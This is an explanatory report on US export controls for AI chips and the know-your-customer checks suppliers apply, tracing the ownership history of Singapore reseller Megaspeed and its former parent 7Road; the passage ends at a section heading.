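# Corporate restructuring by AI chip resellers with state-linked origins, and the know-your-customer rules their suppliers follow

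## Why does it matter where an AI chip buyer comes from?

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted who may receive the most powerful ones, with China as the main target. The dominant supplier, the American company Nvidia, sells largely through other firms, so a chip may be sold several times before it reaches the company that uses it. Some of these resellers began as units of Chinese businesses with state investors and later changed their name, owner or country. A supplier selling to such a reseller has to work out whether US law still treats the reseller as Chinese.

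The best-known case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese games business. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether the company diverted chips to China, which means moving them to a user or place that the rules forbid, but nobody has proved that it did. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

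### One chip and the companies that handle it

An Nvidia processor might go through three sales before it reaches a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia sells it to a server maker, which builds it into a machine and sells the machine to a distributor. The distributor sells the machine to a cloud provider, which keeps it and rents out its computing power to a tenant, such as a company training a language model.

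Supply chains for AI chips vary. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, counts server makers, distributors, system integrators and some cloud companies as direct customers. Its indirect customers, who buy through the direct ones, include other cloud providers, AI developers, ordinary businesses and public bodies. A reseller, which buys hardware only to sell it on, can operate between any two of these companies. At the end of the chain, one company may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may control who logs in. US officials built this division of roles into their 2025 scheme for approving data centres, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

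Each company in the supply chain knows its own customer but has to ask about buyers further down. Nvidia knows the server maker, but it learns the cloud provider's name only if someone passes it back up the chain. Only the cloud provider deals with the tenant, and even it may know just the name on the contract, which may not be that of whoever ends up with the finished model.

Nvidia warns that a customer's headquarters, the shipping address and the end customer may all be in different places. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, home to many server makers, brought in $42.3 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue that year. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers traced to end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter for end customers elsewhere. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) told investors that it has no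 physical control of its products after sale and must rely on the compliance programmes of customers and partners.

Critics see that reliance as the weakness. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, notes that the rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but argues that enforcement still has gaps around intermediaries. Tracing gets harder with each step, because a chip inside a finished server no longer travels as a separate item.

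### What the law calls each move

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on sending controlled goods, software and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says they cover everything inside the United States and all US-origin goods anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign-made goods, either because the goods contain more than a set share of controlled US content (25% by value for most destinations) or because they are the product of certain US technology or of plants built on it. This last category matters for AI chips because Nvidia depends on suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. A chip that has never been in the United States can still be subject to the EAR, and it remains so each time it is resold.

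Whether a sale covered by the EAR needs a licence (BIS's permission for the transaction) depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The Commerce Control List lists items subject to specific controls, including "advanced computing items", which are AI chips above certain performance levels and the servers that contain them.

The regulations give the chip's possible movements three names:

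- An export is a shipment out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

If the Malaysian cloud provider sells its server to the company in the next hall, the sale is an in-country transfer under US rules, even if the server never leaves its rack. A stopover doesn't change the destination of an export, so goods that pass through Singapore on their way to Shanghai count as an export to China.

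Who counts as the exporter depends on where the machine ships from. If it leaves from a warehouse in California, the exporter is normally the "US principal party in interest", in practice the American seller. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, the seller must determine whether the sale needs a licence and obtain one if it does. The exception is a "routed" export, in which the foreign buyer takes responsibility for licensing in writing and the buyer's American agent becomes the exporter. The seller must still pass on anything it knows that is relevant to the licence.

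If the server maker ships from Taiwan instead, the shipment is a reexport and the server maker is responsible for it. A distributor that then sends the machine from Singapore to Malaysia makes a second reexport. Hiring a freight forwarder does not in itself relieve any of these companies of responsibility, because every party to the transaction must comply. The tenant receives no goods, so its position under the rules was unclear for years.

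The most important destinations for AI chips are those in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

### The controls from October 2022 to May 2025

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security released controls on advanced chips and computers containing them (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Nvidia's leading data-centre chips at the time, the A100 and H100, already needed a licence for export to China under restrictions the US government had announced that August. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, weaker versions for Chinese customers that stayed under the limits.

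A second round of rules, on 17 October 2023, covered those versions too. BIS replaced its test of a chip's connection speed with one of "performance density", which is computing power relative to chip size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because it believed that China was using firms and ports elsewhere to get round the first rules, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Most important for a relocated company, from 17 November 2023 a buyer outside China needed a licence if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, was headquartered in China.

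In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and capped how much many other countries could buy. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but they never had to. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, though the older controls on China and on companies with Chinese parents stayed in force, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The formal rescission took another eighteen months.

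In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened one part of its export controls. It began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). However, Nvidia says that the Chinese government has restricted purchases of the chips, and that H200 shipments under the licences made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

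### Shipped onward, or rented from abroad

A Chinese company can open a subsidiary in Malaysia within weeks. If the rules depended only on the delivery address, that subsidiary could buy chips that its parent could not, so the 2023 rules also depend on where the buyer's headquarters is. BIS restated this headquarters test on 31 May 2026. According to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), the guidance was a sign that top-end chips may have been reaching Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. It was unclear how many chips had reached them.

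The Bureau of Industry and Security cites military use as its reason for concern. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) argues that China uses such chips for military planning, autonomous systems and weapons design, and that Chinese buyers pursue them both by diverting hardware and by gaining access to data centres abroad. These two routes differ in law and in the evidence they leave, though public debate often conflates them.

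Diversion means that hardware is physically moved to a place where it is not allowed, as when a server arrives in Malaysia with correct papers and is then sent on to Shenzhen. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Part of its case rests on China's past record and the strong incentive to smuggle, which are more a reason to expect smuggling than a measure of it. Reporters have supplied more direct evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that three American news organisations found widespread signs of banned chips entering China in 2024.

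With remote access, the chips stay at their declared location while a Chinese company uses them over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, reports that BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. As a result, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips. Rental still carried some legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that a seller could need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies for uses related to military intelligence or weapons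 of mass destruction. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 now requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent to Chinese companies on a large scale.

The two routes call for different checks on a customer. A site visit can show that a data centre lacks the power or cooling for the servers it has ordered, which is a reason to suspect diversion. At a rental business, an inspector would find every machine in place, and only the provider's customer records would show who was using them. Nvidia objects to claims that "legitimate and appropriate business" exploits loopholes, and before November 2026 a cloud provider with Chinese tenants could reasonably argue that its business fitted that description.

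It can be hard to tell a cloud provider from a reseller, as Megaspeed shows. It calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner, and a company that keeps its hardware and rents out the computing power is strictly a cloud provider. Yet commentators often discuss it alongside resellers, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* did in December 2025, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has asked whether Nvidia was selling to "pass-through shell companies". If investigators show that Megaspeed sent hardware on to China, it will have acted as a reseller too. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion.

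### Knowing the customer, and knowing whose money is behind it

The phrase "know your customer" (KYC) is more familiar from banking. A bank identifies the account holder and its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. It then monitors the account for as long as the relationship lasts, because it is looking for illicit money and can see the money move. A chip seller asks some of the same questions about identity and ownership, but it is concerned with the goods. BIS's 2025 guidance encourages sellers to ask what the buyer will do with the chips, where it will install them, who the next customer is if it plans to resell, and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. After delivery, the seller can see very little of what happens to the chips unless it arranges to monitor them. A company with clean funds and fully documented owners could satisfy its bank and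 still need an export licence just because its parent is in Shenzhen.

People who worry about Chinese buyers often speak of "state ties", which can mean several things. A state-owned company is one in which a government holds a controlling stake, directly or through another company it controls. A state-invested company has a government body or a fund with public money among its shareholders, but that shareholder may own very few shares and have no say in how the company is run. A Chinese-founded company has founders from China or began operating there, but may have no government shareholder.

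US chip rules make little use of these distinctions. The test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on state ownership. A private company in Hangzhou with no state funding needs a licence, while a company run from Singapore does not need one merely because a Chinese state fund holds a small minority stake, if it has no Chinese parent. Sellers still have to trace shareholdings to find the ultimate parent, and a government shareholder may be a reason to ask harder questions about military use. But a seller that screens only for state ownership will miss most of the buyers the headquarters test covers.

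Megaspeed's link to the state is through its former parent, the games company 7Road. Drawing on a New York Times investigation, Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* described 7Road as backed by state investors when it set up the Singapore unit in 2023. That would mean the state had invested in 7Road, not necessarily that it owned the company, and it leaves open who owned Megaspeed after 7Road gave it up. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

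## How did a Chinese games company's Singapore unit become Megaspeed?

Megaspeed has had three owners. The Chinese games group 7Road owned it until March 2023. Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, owned it for the next eight months, and Swiftdata, a Singapore company, has owned it since. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, the businesswoman who took charge of Megaspeed after the first sale.

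Most of the dates come from company filings in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* traced both changes of owner, and Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, added dates for Swiftdata. The date of Huang's departure comes from a Megaspeed statement reported in Business Standard's *Amid Nvidia controversy, Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in Aug 2025* (2026). It is less certain when Megaspeed became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status for companies that rent out computing power on Nvidia's chips. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, gives the date as four days after the second sale.

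| Date | Change | Owner | Director | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Company forms in Singapore as 7Road International | 7Road | Not reported | The Straits Times |
| March 2023 | 7Road sells the company | Huang Le Limited | Alice Huang, from 6 March | The Straits Times |
| 7 March 2023 | Company takes the name Megaspeed International | Huang Le Limited | Alice Huang | The Straits Times |
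| 31 October 2023 | Tan Yong Pong becomes a director of the newly formed Swiftdata | Huang Le Limited | Alice Huang | Khaleej Times |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata takes over the company and Huang leaves the board | Swiftdata, which Tan wholly owns | Tan Yong Pong and Kang Kai | The Straits Times |
| November 2023, reportedly four days after the sale | Company becomes an Nvidia Cloud Partner | Swiftdata | Tan Yong Pong and Kang Kai | Thairath Online |
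| 30 August 2025 | Huang leaves the company, by Megaspeed's account | Swiftdata | Tan Yong Pong | Business Standard |
| November 2026 | Register lists Tan as sole director | Swiftdata | Tan Yong Pong | The Straits Times |

The change of directors came in the month between BIS publishing its headquarters test and the test taking effect on 17 November 2023. Tan became a director of Swiftdata two weeks after publication and joined Megaspeed's board less than two weeks after that. The timing would fit a company preparing for the new rule, but it would equally fit a buyer who wanted to enter AI computing during a boom. 7Road had also given up the company seven months before BIS announced anything about headquarters.

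The register shows that Megaspeed's legal entity dates back to 2015. The company belonged to 7Road for more than seven years before it started its cloud business in 2023, under a new name and a new owner. News reports often give 2023 as the year Megaspeed was founded. Bloomberg does, and The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) dated the company's creation to that year, when 7Road split off its overseas operation.

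### Alice Huang's role

The register lists Huang as a director and managing director of Megaspeed from March to November 2023, with no role afterwards. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes a larger and longer role. Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang* reports that the ministry identified her as chief executive, chairperson and one of the company's key controllers when it explained why police had looked into her in 2025. The New York Times found that she had also called herself chief executive.

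The ministry's version is more convincing. People can leave a board and still run the company, and Megaspeed itself said that Huang left 21 months after she gave up her directorship. Singapore police also concluded that she knowingly played down her role when they interviewed her.

C4ADS, which reviewed corporate records, found that Huang became the controlling shareholder in March 2023. Swiftdata has held all the shares on the register since November 2023, but some reports still describe Huang as the controlling shareholder, including CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, published when the United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List. It is unknown whether she kept some financial interest that the register would not show. The ministry's phrase "key controller" could cover such an interest, or could mean only that she made the decisions.

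Huang also owned a Hong Kong company that traded with Megaspeed, VFO International Group, which began in 2018 as a health and beauty firm and by 2024 was selling Nvidia-branded networking equipment and other computer parts. The Straits Times examined 105 trade entries for VFO. Ninety listed Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as the buyer, and ten listed its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. In another 13 entries, VFO bought from the Indonesian company. One consignment can produce several entries, so these are not counts of shipments.

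Such deals are legal. Themin Suwardy, an accounting professor at Singapore Management University, told the paper that the parties should disclose them and price them at market value, because someone with an interest in both companies has a conflict. Private companies rarely publish the information outsiders would need to check this.

In April 2025, Huang transferred her VFO shares to Linden Vale, another British Virgin Islands company, and in June she resigned as a director. VFO then became Pine Vale. Linden Vale and Huang Le Limited give the same address in the islands' capital, but this is weak evidence of a common owner because many unrelated companies use the same registered-agent address. Nobody has established who ultimately owns Linden Vale.

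### Was 7Road government-owned?

In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called 7Road a "Chinese government-owned cloud company", citing the New York Times investigation, which had made a narrower claim. The Times reported that 7Road had ties to state-backed investors and that its owners include China's central government and several local governments, but it did not give the size of any government stake. Its evidence was records from the corporate-data platforms WireScreen and Sayari, and analysis by C4ADS.

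Without knowing the size of the state's stake, nobody can tell whether 7Road is state-owned or only state-invested. EMIS, a provider of company data, lists 7Road's five largest holdings as 15.62%, 12.81%, 12.03%, 6.89% and 6.37%, without publicly naming the holders. If these figures are right, no shareholder has a majority and the five together hold just under 54%, though the same government could control several of them. The figures may be unreliable, because the same profile lists 7Road's incorporation date as May 2026, years after its shares began trading.

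One named shareholder in 7Road is Century Huatong, a Chinese company, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Mint's *Who is behind China's $270 million AI server network?* Century Huatong also owns 70% of a company where Alice Huang was once a director, and a Shanghai state-backed fund used to hold shares in one of its subsidiaries. These links show public money in the same business network as 7Road, but not that a government controls the company.

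The New York Times reported that before Huang became involved with Megaspeed, she had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road and had ties to state-backed firms. US authorities suspect her of being a Chinese spy. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless, and Singapore's home ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage. Even if the suspicion about the former executive proved correct, it would not make the state an owner of either company.

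On the available evidence, 7Road is state-invested, and Cotton's term "government-owned" is too strong. Megaspeed is one step further removed from the state, since 7Road sold it in March 2023.

### What 7Road gave up

7Road Holdings was mainly a games company rather than a cloud company. According to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*, online games brought in 75% of its revenue that year and cloud computing about 24%, or RMB148 million (roughly $21 million). It describes itself as a leading game developer and operator in China, but it is registered in the Cayman Islands and listed in Hong Kong. Someone who checked only where the parent was registered would therefore have found no Chinese parent even before the sale.

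7Road had invested in cloud computing but was pulling back. It spent RMB183 million on servers and other equipment in 2022 and RMB4 million in 2023, and it wrote down its cloud assets by about RMB95 million. It told investors that small and medium-sized providers were struggling to compete with China's internet giants. It still held about 2.2% of Shanghai Silicon, whose products are used in graphics processors, among other things, and it regarded the investment as upstream of its cloud business.

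In March 2024, 7Road agreed to sell Shanghai Lingsu, the subsidiary that ran most of its cloud business, for RMB14.85 million. This deal was separate from the sale of Megaspeed, its Singapore unit, in March 2023. The two are easy to confuse, partly because 7Road's announcement at one point dates the Shanghai Lingsu agreement to 28 March 2023. The year appears to be an error, because 7Road lists the deal among events after the end of 2023 and refers readers to an announcement of 28 March 2024.

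7Road reported no other material disposals of subsidiaries in 2023, and its gain on selling subsidiaries that year was RMB13,000, less than $2,000. The gain is the amount by which the price exceeded the book value of what 7Road sold, so the price itself could have been larger. Together, these facts suggest that the Singapore unit mattered little to 7Road's finances and that 7Road sold it for about book value. They also suggest that Megaspeed did not take over a sizeable existing cloud operation. 7Road described its cloud services as a business in mainland China, and most of the group's long-term assets were there.

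Huang, the buyer, had already sold a business to 7Road and worked for one of its investors before she took over its Singapore subsidiary. In 2019, 7Road agreed to pay one billion yuan for the business, a games operation belonging to Huang and a company she owned, Maple Vale. For a supplier trying to decide whether the March 2023 sale was a real separation, this history is more useful than the size of the gain. It is a reason to ask what the two sides agreed about money, staff and customers after the sale, which 7Road's results do not disclose.

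### Tan Yong Pong and Swiftdata

Swiftdata owns all 10 million Megaspeed shares, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Tan, a Singaporean who also uses the name James Tan, owns Swiftdata and is the only director of both companies. He signed Megaspeed's statement of 12 November 2026 as its chairman and chief executive.

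Reporters have had trouble finding him. The New York Times placed him in Shanghai, based on business records and his social media account. In October 2025, a relative at his registered home in Singapore told The Straits Times that he no longer lived there and was believed to be in China. Cheong and Lim (2025) followed his business interests across Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan in *The Megaspeed Mystery*. At the address of Monster Investment, another company he owns, they found a co-working space whose receptionist could find no record of the company.

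Swiftdata has been just as hard to find. In April 2026 it moved its registered address from an office building in Jurong East to a unit in Midview City, another Singapore business complex. An interior design firm had occupied that unit for more than four years, and its co-founder said he had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The same woman was company secretary to both Swiftdata and the design firm, so a secretarial agent's address might explain the overlap. By 24 November, Swiftdata had moved its registration again, to Megaspeed's office. The secretary had resigned from both Swiftdata and Megaspeed two weeks earlier.

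As far as outsiders can tell, Megaspeed's owner is a registered holding company made up of one man, with no other staff and no premises. None of this is illegal in itself, and holding companies often have no staff or premises.

### The subsidiaries

Megaspeed operates mostly through subsidiaries. In early 2024 it set up Speedmatrix in Malaysia, which became the main buyer of its hardware. The group has a second Malaysian company, also called Megaspeed International, and units in Indonesia and Thailand. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Hires US Law Firm to Audit GPUs*, a repost of a Reuters report, also lists affiliates in the United States and Australia, both formed in 2024.

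Kai Kang is the sole officer of the American and Australian companies and a director of the Malaysian, Indonesian and Thai units. He appears to be the Kang Kai who joined the Singapore board alongside Tan in November 2023 and later left it. The home address in his filings is a newsagent's shop in rural Victoria. When Reuters visited, a woman who said she was his mother told the reporter that he was based in Shanghai and had nothing to do with the Singapore company. The latter claim is hard to reconcile with the register.

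Sources disagree about whether another Malaysian company, MSFusion, is a Megaspeed subsidiary. The Straits Times lists it as one, but MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed. Daily Sabah's *What to know about Megaspeed, blacklisted tech firm with opaque ties*, an AFP report, found that a Cayman Islands holding company owns MSFusion, which supports the company's denial on the question of who holds its shares. But Tan is a director of MSFusion, Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, and MSFusion shares its company secretary and registered address with both of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. "Affiliate" is probably a safer word than "subsidiary", at least until someone establishes who owns the Cayman company.

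### Where did the money come from?

Megaspeed grew from a very small company at the end of 2023 to a very large one a year later. The figures below come from its Singapore filings, as The Straits Times, Khaleej Times and Thairath Online reported them.

| US dollars | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 32.9 million | Almost 3 billion |
| Total liabilities | 22.9 million | Almost 3 billion |
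| Revenue | Zero or almost zero | 294.3 million |
| Loss after tax | 21,283 | 20 million |
| Cash at year end | 5.7 million | Not reported |

Megaspeed funded nearly all of its growth with debts and other obligations. At the end of 2023, its assets exceeded its liabilities by $10 million, about the same as the cash it had raised from financing that year. It lost twice that amount in 2024, so unless its owner put in more capital that year, it ended the year owing slightly more than it owned.

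Megaspeed spent only $844,555 on investing activities in 2024, the category where a cash purchase of servers would normally appear. The billions in new assets were therefore probably not machines that the Singapore company had bought with its own cash. They could be money owed by subsidiaries, advance payments to suppliers, stock, or equipment bought on credit. The auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion, meaning they found the statements fairly presented, but such an opinion does not verify who ultimately provided the money. Megaspeed has not published accounts for 2025.

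The New York Times investigated in October 2025 but could not determine where the money for the chips had come from. Much of it now appears to have come from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, drew on 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. The deposits covered 615 computing modules and 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, under an agreement that runs until March 2028.

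The customer paid billions of dollars up front for computing power, and Megaspeed could use the money to build the capacity. A person familiar with the deal told CNA that the prepayment was about $4.2 billion, shared between Megaspeed and other companies, and that Apex took a pledge over some of their assets in return. The same person said such prepayments were common in the data-centre business. The $4.2 billion may well include the deposits in the internal records, so adding them together could count the same money twice.

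The recorded entries total $13.3 billion, but that figure includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through. The March 2025 deposits also don't explain a balance sheet that had reached almost $3 billion three months earlier. Apex was already a customer in late 2024, with monthly computing contracts worth $14 million to $16 million, and the deposits amended an existing agreement, so it may have made earlier payments. It is still unclear who else financed Megaspeed's first year of buying.

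It is also unclear whether all of Megaspeed's $294 million in 2024 revenue came from outside customers. The records include about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between its own companies in Singapore and Malaysia. If the 2024 accounts cover only the Singapore company, some of the revenue could have come from its subsidiaries. Accounts for the whole group should exclude sales between its companies. The published figures do not show which companies the accounts cover, but a supplier could find out by asking for the full accounts.

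Alibaba's refundable deposit is a debt that comes with no shares, so it does not make Alibaba an owner. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips* reported CNN's finding that Singapore corporate records show Alibaba funding, but gave no amount or shareholding. That funding could be the same arrangement. Still, a customer that has paid billions in advance and holds a claim on the equipment can have considerable influence over a company. According to CNA, the Financial Times reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an Nvidia partner. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted controlled chips and is contesting Apex's place on the Entity List.

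### Is Megaspeed Chinese-owned?

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times in October 2025 that Nvidia's compliance team had found that Megaspeed had "no China shareholders" and that the company that fully "owned and operated" it had its headquarters outside China. Megaspeed has said less about its ownership. It told the Times that it "is a Singapore-based company" that complies with US export rules. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* reported that in December 2025 Megaspeed cited inspections by the US and Malaysian governments and by Nvidia as proof that it was "a compliant and legitimate company". Its November 2026 statement is also about compliance.

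The public record supports the part of Nvidia's claim about shareholders. Swiftdata is a Singapore company owned by a Singaporean, and no known filing shows a Chinese shareholder after November 2023. The register gives no basis for calling Megaspeed a Chinese subsidiary today, as some commentary does.

The claim that the company was "operated" outside China is much more doubtful. A human resources manager at the Singapore office told the New York Times that most of the directors were based in China and seldom visited, that Tan was never there, and that most of the clients were Chinese. Tan and Kang both appear to live in Shanghai. This evidence comes from employees, relatives and social media, and reporters gathered most of it in 2025 or later. It does not prove where the company's decisions were made in November 2023, but it all suggests China. US rules depend on where a company has its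 headquarters, so having a Singaporean owner does not settle the matter.

Tan may also hold the shares for someone else. A share register would look the same either way, because it records the holder's name. C4ADS (2026) concluded that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China, but it did not name a hidden owner. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, counted the company's ownership claims among "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia hesitate. Tan had no known record in AI computing, and neither he nor Megaspeed has made public what he paid Huang Le Limited for the company or whose money he used. Evidence of both would settle whether he holds the shares for himself.

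## What does a new name, owner or country do to a supplier's checks?

A supplier that looked up Megaspeed in 2024 would have found a Singapore company, a Singaporean owner and no Chinese shareholder. Those details could be accurate and still omit 7Road, because most customer checks describe a company as it is at the time.

Suppliers rely on four basic checks. A name search compares the customer's name with government blacklists. An ownership search traces the customer's shareholders up to the ultimate parent. An address search looks for blacklisted companies at the same premises. A check of the incorporation date gives a hint about why the company exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests paying attention to buyers formed after October 2022, when the chip controls began. Each of the changes below weakens at least one of these checks, and each also happens at ordinary companies.

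| Change | Check it weakens | Trace that remains | Question that recovers the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Name search | Registration number, former names, old contracts | What names has this legal entity used, and until when? |
| Sale to a manager or founder | Ownership search | The buyer's career, the former parent's accounts | Who paid, and with whose money? |
| Offshore holding company | Ownership search | The date the shares moved and who held them before | Who is the beneficial owner, and which documents prove it? |
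| New owner of record | Ownership search | Shared directors, secretary or address | Does the owner have money, staff or business of its own? |
| Move of headquarters | Address match | Staff, directors and operations left behind | Where do the people who run the company work? |
| New subsidiary in a third country | Name search, date of incorporation | Group accounts, shared directors | Which group company will own the hardware, and which will use it? |
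| New firm started by former staff | Name search, ownership search | Patents, phone numbers, premises | Where did the founders, engineers and first customers come from? |

### Names, addresses and dates

A new name is the easiest change to make and to detect. A renamed Singapore company keeps its registration number, so a supplier that searches by number will still connect Megaspeed International with 7Road International.

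The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to keep up with new names by publishing aliases. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) lists eight aliases and 19 addresses for one Chinese server maker, Inspur Electronic Information Industry. Three of the addresses are 1036 Inspur Road, 1036 Wave Road and 1036 Langchao Road, all in Jinan. Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and means "wave", so these are almost certainly the same address, but software that only compares spellings would treat them as three.

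Checking a buyer's date of incorporation can wrongly clear a buyer or wrongly flag one. Megaspeed's legal entity dates from 2015, so it easily passes the October 2022 test. A better question for such a buyer, also in the 2025 guidance, is whether it received any advanced AI chips before October 2022. Megaspeed had no cloud business until 2023, so the answer would almost certainly have been no. Applying the date test to the owner also helps, since Swiftdata was only weeks old when it took over Megaspeed.

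### Owners

When a company sells a business to one of its own executives, a search of the business's owners no longer shows the seller, but the two may still be connected. Sugon, a Chinese maker of high-performance servers, was added to the Entity List in June 2019. Asia Times found that the next month it sold its 30% stake in another server maker, Suma, to a firm whose legal representative was Nie Hua, a senior Sugon executive. A supplier that then searched Suma's shareholders would have found an unfamiliar firm, and would have had to look up Nie by name to find the link to Sugon. Suppliers should therefore check people as well as companies.

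An offshore holding company makes a customer's owners harder to trace, because its own shareholders are usually not public. Megaspeed's first owner after 7Road, Huang Le Limited, was an offshore holding company. The Singapore register still records when Megaspeed's shares changed hands and who held them before, but only the customer can say who owns the holding company. BIS treats a refusal to say where the ultimate parent is located, or an incomplete answer, as a red flag.

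Ownership can be hard to trace even when no offshore companies are involved. Taipei Times (2023) reported that Inspur directly owned shares in about 30 firms, some of which had dozens of units of their own, and that Inspur's joint venture with the American company Cisco was three layers down.

A new owner of record poses a different problem, because the supplier can complete its ownership search and find nothing wrong. Swiftdata shares a director, secretary and address with Megaspeed, but this is weak evidence of concealment because many holding companies share these with their subsidiaries. The overlaps do mean that the supplier has learned almost nothing new about who controls the customer.

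### Moves abroad and new subsidiaries

The fast-fashion company Shein moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2021 and deregistered its original Nanjing parent in April 2023, according to The Wire China (2023). Anyone searching for a Chinese parent now finds a dissolved company, but Shein's roughly 10,000 suppliers stayed in Guangdong. For a cloud provider, the equivalent evidence of continuing ties to its original country would be where its engineers, finance staff and directors work.

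Name checks can miss a listed company's new subsidiaries because the Entity List names particular companies. If a listed company opens a unit in Malaysia under a new name, a search for that name will find nothing. The Affiliates Rule would extend the listing to units that are at least 50% owned by listed companies, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). The date of incorporation doesn't help much either, because a unit formed last month may belong to a respectable group that has traded for decades. The supplier needs the group's structure chart to interpret the date.

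### A new firm with familiar people

A change is hardest to detect when a new company with new shareholders employs the old company's staff. No register has to record the link between the two companies, so evidence of it comes from how the new company operates.

The Wire China followed several of these in July 2026 while reviewing Nvidia's list of Chinese partners. One partner, Changkuai, says it was founded in 2023. But the licence number on its website, which Chinese sites must display, belongs to Hygon, a chip designer on the Entity List whose top shareholder is Sugon. Changkuai's ten recent patent applications all list the same three inventors, whose names also appear on Sugon's patents.

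Another partner, Rithmax, registered phone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use, and it markets four of its servers with the same wording as Inspur. At least 22 inventors on its patent applications share names with inventors at an Inspur subsidiary. Many Chinese people have the same name, so one match would mean little, but 22 are very unlikely to be chance. The engineers probably came from that subsidiary, though this does not prove that Inspur controls Rithmax. Corporate records list Rithmax's owners as investment funds of the Xiamen local government. Changkuai, Rithmax, Sugon and Inspur did not respond to The Wire China's questions.

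Few sales teams could research every customer this thoroughly. A supplier could reasonably limit this research to new firms placing large orders, and start by asking where the founders worked before.

### "Singapore-washing" and the ordinary reasons to move

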